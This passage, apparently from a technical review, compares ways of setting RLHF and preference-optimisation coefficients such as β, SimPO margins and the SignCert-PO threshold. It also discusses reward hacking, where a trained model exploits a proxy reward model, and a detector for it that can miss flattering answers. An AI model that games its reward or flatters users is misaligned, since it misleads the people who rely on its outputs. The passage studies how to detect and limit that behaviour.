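This is method A with real numbers. When β is tuned separately for each kind of data, the two averages have a mean of 37.0%. The best single β for both, 0.3, gives a mean of 32.5%. Using the best β from each kind of data on the other gives 7.0% and 33.0%, a mean of 20.0%.

Fan and colleagues ran a similar test on SimPO's margin, with β set to 2 for low-gap data and 10 for high-gap data. On low-gap pairs, margins of 6, 3 and 1 gave win rates of 3.2%, 46.9% and 49.5%. On high-gap pairs, they gave 31.5%, 30.7% and 30.2%. A margin of 1 is nearly the best in both cases, so the sensitivity score is less than one point, but a developer would need results from both kinds of data to know that. One who tuned only on the high-gap data would have picked 6, which gains about a point over a margin of 1 there but gives a win rate of only 3.2% on the low-gap data.

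The best β can even differ between prompts in a single run. Miao and colleagues trained models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of their own method, InfoRM. On harmlessness, ordinary RLHF on Llama 3 8B lost to InfoRM by 69.2% to 6.5% without a KL penalty, with ties making up the rest, but won by 27.3% to 25.1% with one. On helpfulness, the penalty made RLHF worse. It lost by 40.5% to 20.1% without the penalty and by 63.1% to 12.1% with it. Both versions were compared with InfoRM rather than with each other, but the results suggest that the weight that suits one kind of prompt is wrong for the other.

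### What carrying over does to a mitigation's lead

The SignCert-PO experiments cover enough settings to try the carried-over score on a real mitigation. The team ran six values of SignCert-PO's own setting, the share of answers below its threshold, in each of eight setups, which combine two models with four amounts of preference data. They retuned β each time, so the calculation tests only the threshold. The baseline, Dr.GRPO, averages 69.3% over the eight setups.

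| How the user chooses the threshold | Average win rate | Lead over Dr.GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Separately in each setup | 77.1% | 7.7 points |
| One value, the best on average | 73.6% | 4.3 points |
| The best value in the other seven setups | 71.5% | 2.2 points |

SignCert-PO loses more than two-thirds of its lead over the baseline when its threshold can't be tuned on the setup being tested. The remaining lead comes entirely from Pythia 1B with the smallest dataset, where SignCert-PO with a carried-over threshold still beats the baseline by 21.8 points. Over the other seven setups, it trails the baseline by 0.7 points.

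The best threshold for SignCert-PO varied a lot. With the least preference data, Pythia did best with 40% of answers below the threshold, and Qwen did best with 10%, the lowest value tried. This is a little surprising, since the threshold is a share of each batch and so has no units, but evidently that isn't enough to make a setting transfer from one model to another.

Six of the eight setups have only one seed, and noise inflates the sensitivity score. The best of six runs in each setup is likely to have scored high partly by chance, while averaging a fixed setting over eight setups cancels most of the noise. If all six settings were equally good, and single runs had a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected sensitivity would still be about 2.2 points, compared with the measured 3.4. Adkins and colleagues avoided this problem with 200 runs per setting, which is more than any RLHF team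 can run. The carried-over score is less affected by this noise, because the result in the held-out setup isn't used to choose the setting.

Normalising scores can amplify noise. With Qwen and 2.3 million preference pairs, win rates at the six thresholds differed by about as much as they would by chance. Normalising would stretch those small differences to fill the scale, giving them as much weight as the 40-point range for Pythia with the least data. Win rates are already on a common scale, so it is safer not to normalise them here.

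### A coefficient from a formula

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a coefficient from two quantities that a developer can measure or estimate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy reward over the starting model's answers, and *r* the correlation between proxy and true reward over those same answers. They prove that

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

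where χ² is the divergence from the starting model. A developer can't maximise the left side but can maximise the right, which amounts to maximising proxy reward minus λ√χ² with

$$\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The penalty weakens as the proxy improves. σ is easy to get by sampling answers from the starting model and scoring them with the reward model.

Estimating the correlation requires some human judgement. One way is to have people rate a few hundred of the starting model's answers and correlate the ratings with the proxy's scores. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so it makes sense to subtract each prompt's average before computing the correlation. With 200 independent answers and a true correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.05. Noise in the ratings lowers the estimate, which makes the chosen penalty stronger.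 Laidlaw and colleagues also show that *r* is at least 1 − ε if the proxy's mean squared error is at most a share ε of the true reward's variance, but using this bound requires knowing the true reward's scale.

A developer who has only comparisons can use the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the starting model. If the differences in proxy and true reward follow a joint normal distribution, the two rewards agree on a share ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π of pairs. Inverting this gives the coefficient:

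| Pairs ranked correctly | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation *r* | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Coefficient λ | 0.95σ | 0.81σ | 0.59σ | 0.31σ |

For a reward model of ordinary accuracy, a good coefficient is somewhat below one standard deviation (σ) of the proxy reward. The choice depends mostly on σ, so a rough estimate of *r* is enough.

The true rewards below show how well that advice works in Laidlaw and colleagues' four control tasks. They are given at three multiples of σ, using the version of the χ² penalty that did best in each task. Traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands.

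| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| 0.2σ | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| 0.5σ | −1.38 | −10.78 | −50.9 | 8.61 |
| 1σ | −1.85 | −10.73 | −113.3 | 7.99 |

The best coefficient was 0.2σ in all four tasks. The formula gives that value only for a correlation of 0.98, so for most proxies it makes the penalty too strong. But a user who set 0.5σ everywhere, without tuning, would have kept at least 80% of the best gain in every task. The agreement on 0.2σ is partly luck, since picking the best version of the penalty required the true reward, and the best coefficient for the other versions ranged from 0.02σ to 1σ. The insulin result at 1σ also shows that the bound doesn't protect a real training run, which may fail to maximise the bound's right-hand side.

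In RLHF the formula works less well. The range of coefficients that Laidlaw and colleagues tested implies a σ of about 0.8, so for a reward model with 70% accuracy the formula gives a λ of about 0.65. Of the coefficients they tried, 0.0008 worked best, and the two nearest to the formula's value (0.25 and 0.8) both left the model slightly worse than before training.

The comparison isn't fair to the formula, because the formula gives a coefficient λ for the square root of the χ² divergence, while their RLHF code penalises the divergence itself. The two penalties have the same gradient when the coefficient on the divergence is λ divided by twice the square root of the divergence. At a divergence of 100, a λ of 0.65 becomes 0.03, close to a coefficient that did improve gold reward. At a divergence of 1, it becomes 0.3, which is too strong. The developer can't know the divergence before training,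 so they would have to guess it to convert λ. Penalising the square root directly is simpler, but how well that works in RLHF still needs to be tested.

The formula at least errs toward too strong a penalty, which is the safer mistake. In that sweep, too strong a penalty lowered gold reward by about 0.2 points, while no penalty lowered it by about 7.

There is no such formula for the KL penalty, but dividing the coefficient by σ helps there too. For the KL penalty on actions, which RLHF uses, the best coefficient was 0.00025 in traffic, 0.016 for tomatoes and 0.06 in the pandemic simulator, a 240-fold range. Expressed as multiples of σ, these are 1.25, 0.32 and 0.75, a 4-fold range. In insulin dosing, no coefficient for this penalty beat the starting policy. In RLHF the best value was about 0.03σ, a tenth of the lowest of these multiples. Scaling by σ therefore removes an avoidable source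 of error, but a developer still has to borrow the multiple from a similar project.

### Tuning by a hacking detector

A developer with enough compute for a sweep but no gold model could rank the runs by some sign of overoptimization. Miao and colleagues propose one such sign, the outlier share, for both early stopping and tuning.

The detector depends on a special reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a narrow internal representation, trained to keep what predicts human preference and discard the rest. Miao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the starting model's answers in that space. For each answer from the trained model, they compute the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre relative to the spread in that direction. If the normal distribution is right, the squared distance follows a known distribution, and the detector flags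 any answer at a distance that fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers would reach.

Across four language models and 15 datasets, the answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking appeared as outliers in this space. To tune β, one would train at several values and compare the share of flagged answers across runs.

A sensible rule would be to take the run with the highest proxy reward among those whose flagged share stays near 1%. A low share alone isn't enough, because a model that never changed would have about 1% flagged and look perfect. The rule still depends on the detector catching every kind of exploit, including any that look ordinary inside the reward model. The detector would miss a flattering answer that resembles the starting model's own flattery.

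Using the detector also requires training InfoRM, which has its own setting for how strongly to compress information, because Miao and colleagues did not see the outlier pattern in standard reward models. They also propose a penalty on the same distance that the detector uses. A developer can't tune that penalty's weight with the detector alone, because a heavier weight lowers the share of answers flagged whether or not the answers improve.

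### Adapting the coefficient, or doing without it

Another response is to let the training procedure set the coefficient. The oldest version adjusts β during the run to hold KL divergence at a target. Because the target is in nats, it doesn't depend on the reward model's scale. But the right target still varies between setups. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks depends on the reward model. Wolf and colleagues' iterated runs collapsed past about 200 nats, while the Dr.GRPO baseline for Pythia 1B peaked at around 100.

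Most newer attempts concern direct training on preference pairs. Fan and colleagues start from SimPO, which multiplies each answer's average log-probability per token by β. They divide the difference between the two answers' values by the absolute value of their sum, so β cancels and leaves a ratio between −1 and 1. Training then pushes this ratio up to a target, ξ, which is the only remaining setting.

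They set ξ from the starting model. Before training, they compute the ratio for every pair in the dataset and pick a high percentile, the 90th to 95th for low-gap data and the 97th to 99.9th for high-gap data. This needs no gold reward and, unlike a fixed margin of 6, adjusts to each dataset, but it requires knowing which kind of data one has. The percentile ranges are recommendations from the method's developers, and the experience with SignCert-PO's threshold is a reason to test them on new setups before trusting them.

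Liao and colleagues instead give each preference pair its own margin. For each answer they compute how much more probable the prompt makes it than it would be with no prompt at all, as a difference in log-probabilities. Let Δ be the preferred answer's value minus the rejected one's. The margin is

$$\gamma = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\min})\, e^{-\max(0,\,\Delta)}.$$

When the model doesn't yet connect the preferred answer more closely with the prompt than the rejected one, Δ is zero or less and the pair gets the full margin. The adjustable part of the margin shrinks to 37% at Δ = 1 and 5% at Δ = 3, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still confuses. This adapts the margin within a dataset, but the user now has to choose two bounds instead of one margin, and still has to choose β. Such a method may well be less sensitive than SimPO, but showing this would require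 holding the bounds fixed across several datasets, as Adkins and colleagues do with PPO's settings.

SimPER, a method from 2025, has no coefficient or margin, so its tuned and fixed scores are the same. It builds its reward from perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts an answer. Fan and colleagues call its performance unsatisfactory, and Liao and colleagues warn that it may do worse on inconsistent preference data, though both groups were promoting competing methods. Even if they are right about its peak, the relevant comparison for a developer without gold reward is with DPO or SimPO at a borrowed setting. In the DPO example above, that score was 20.0% rather than 37.0%.
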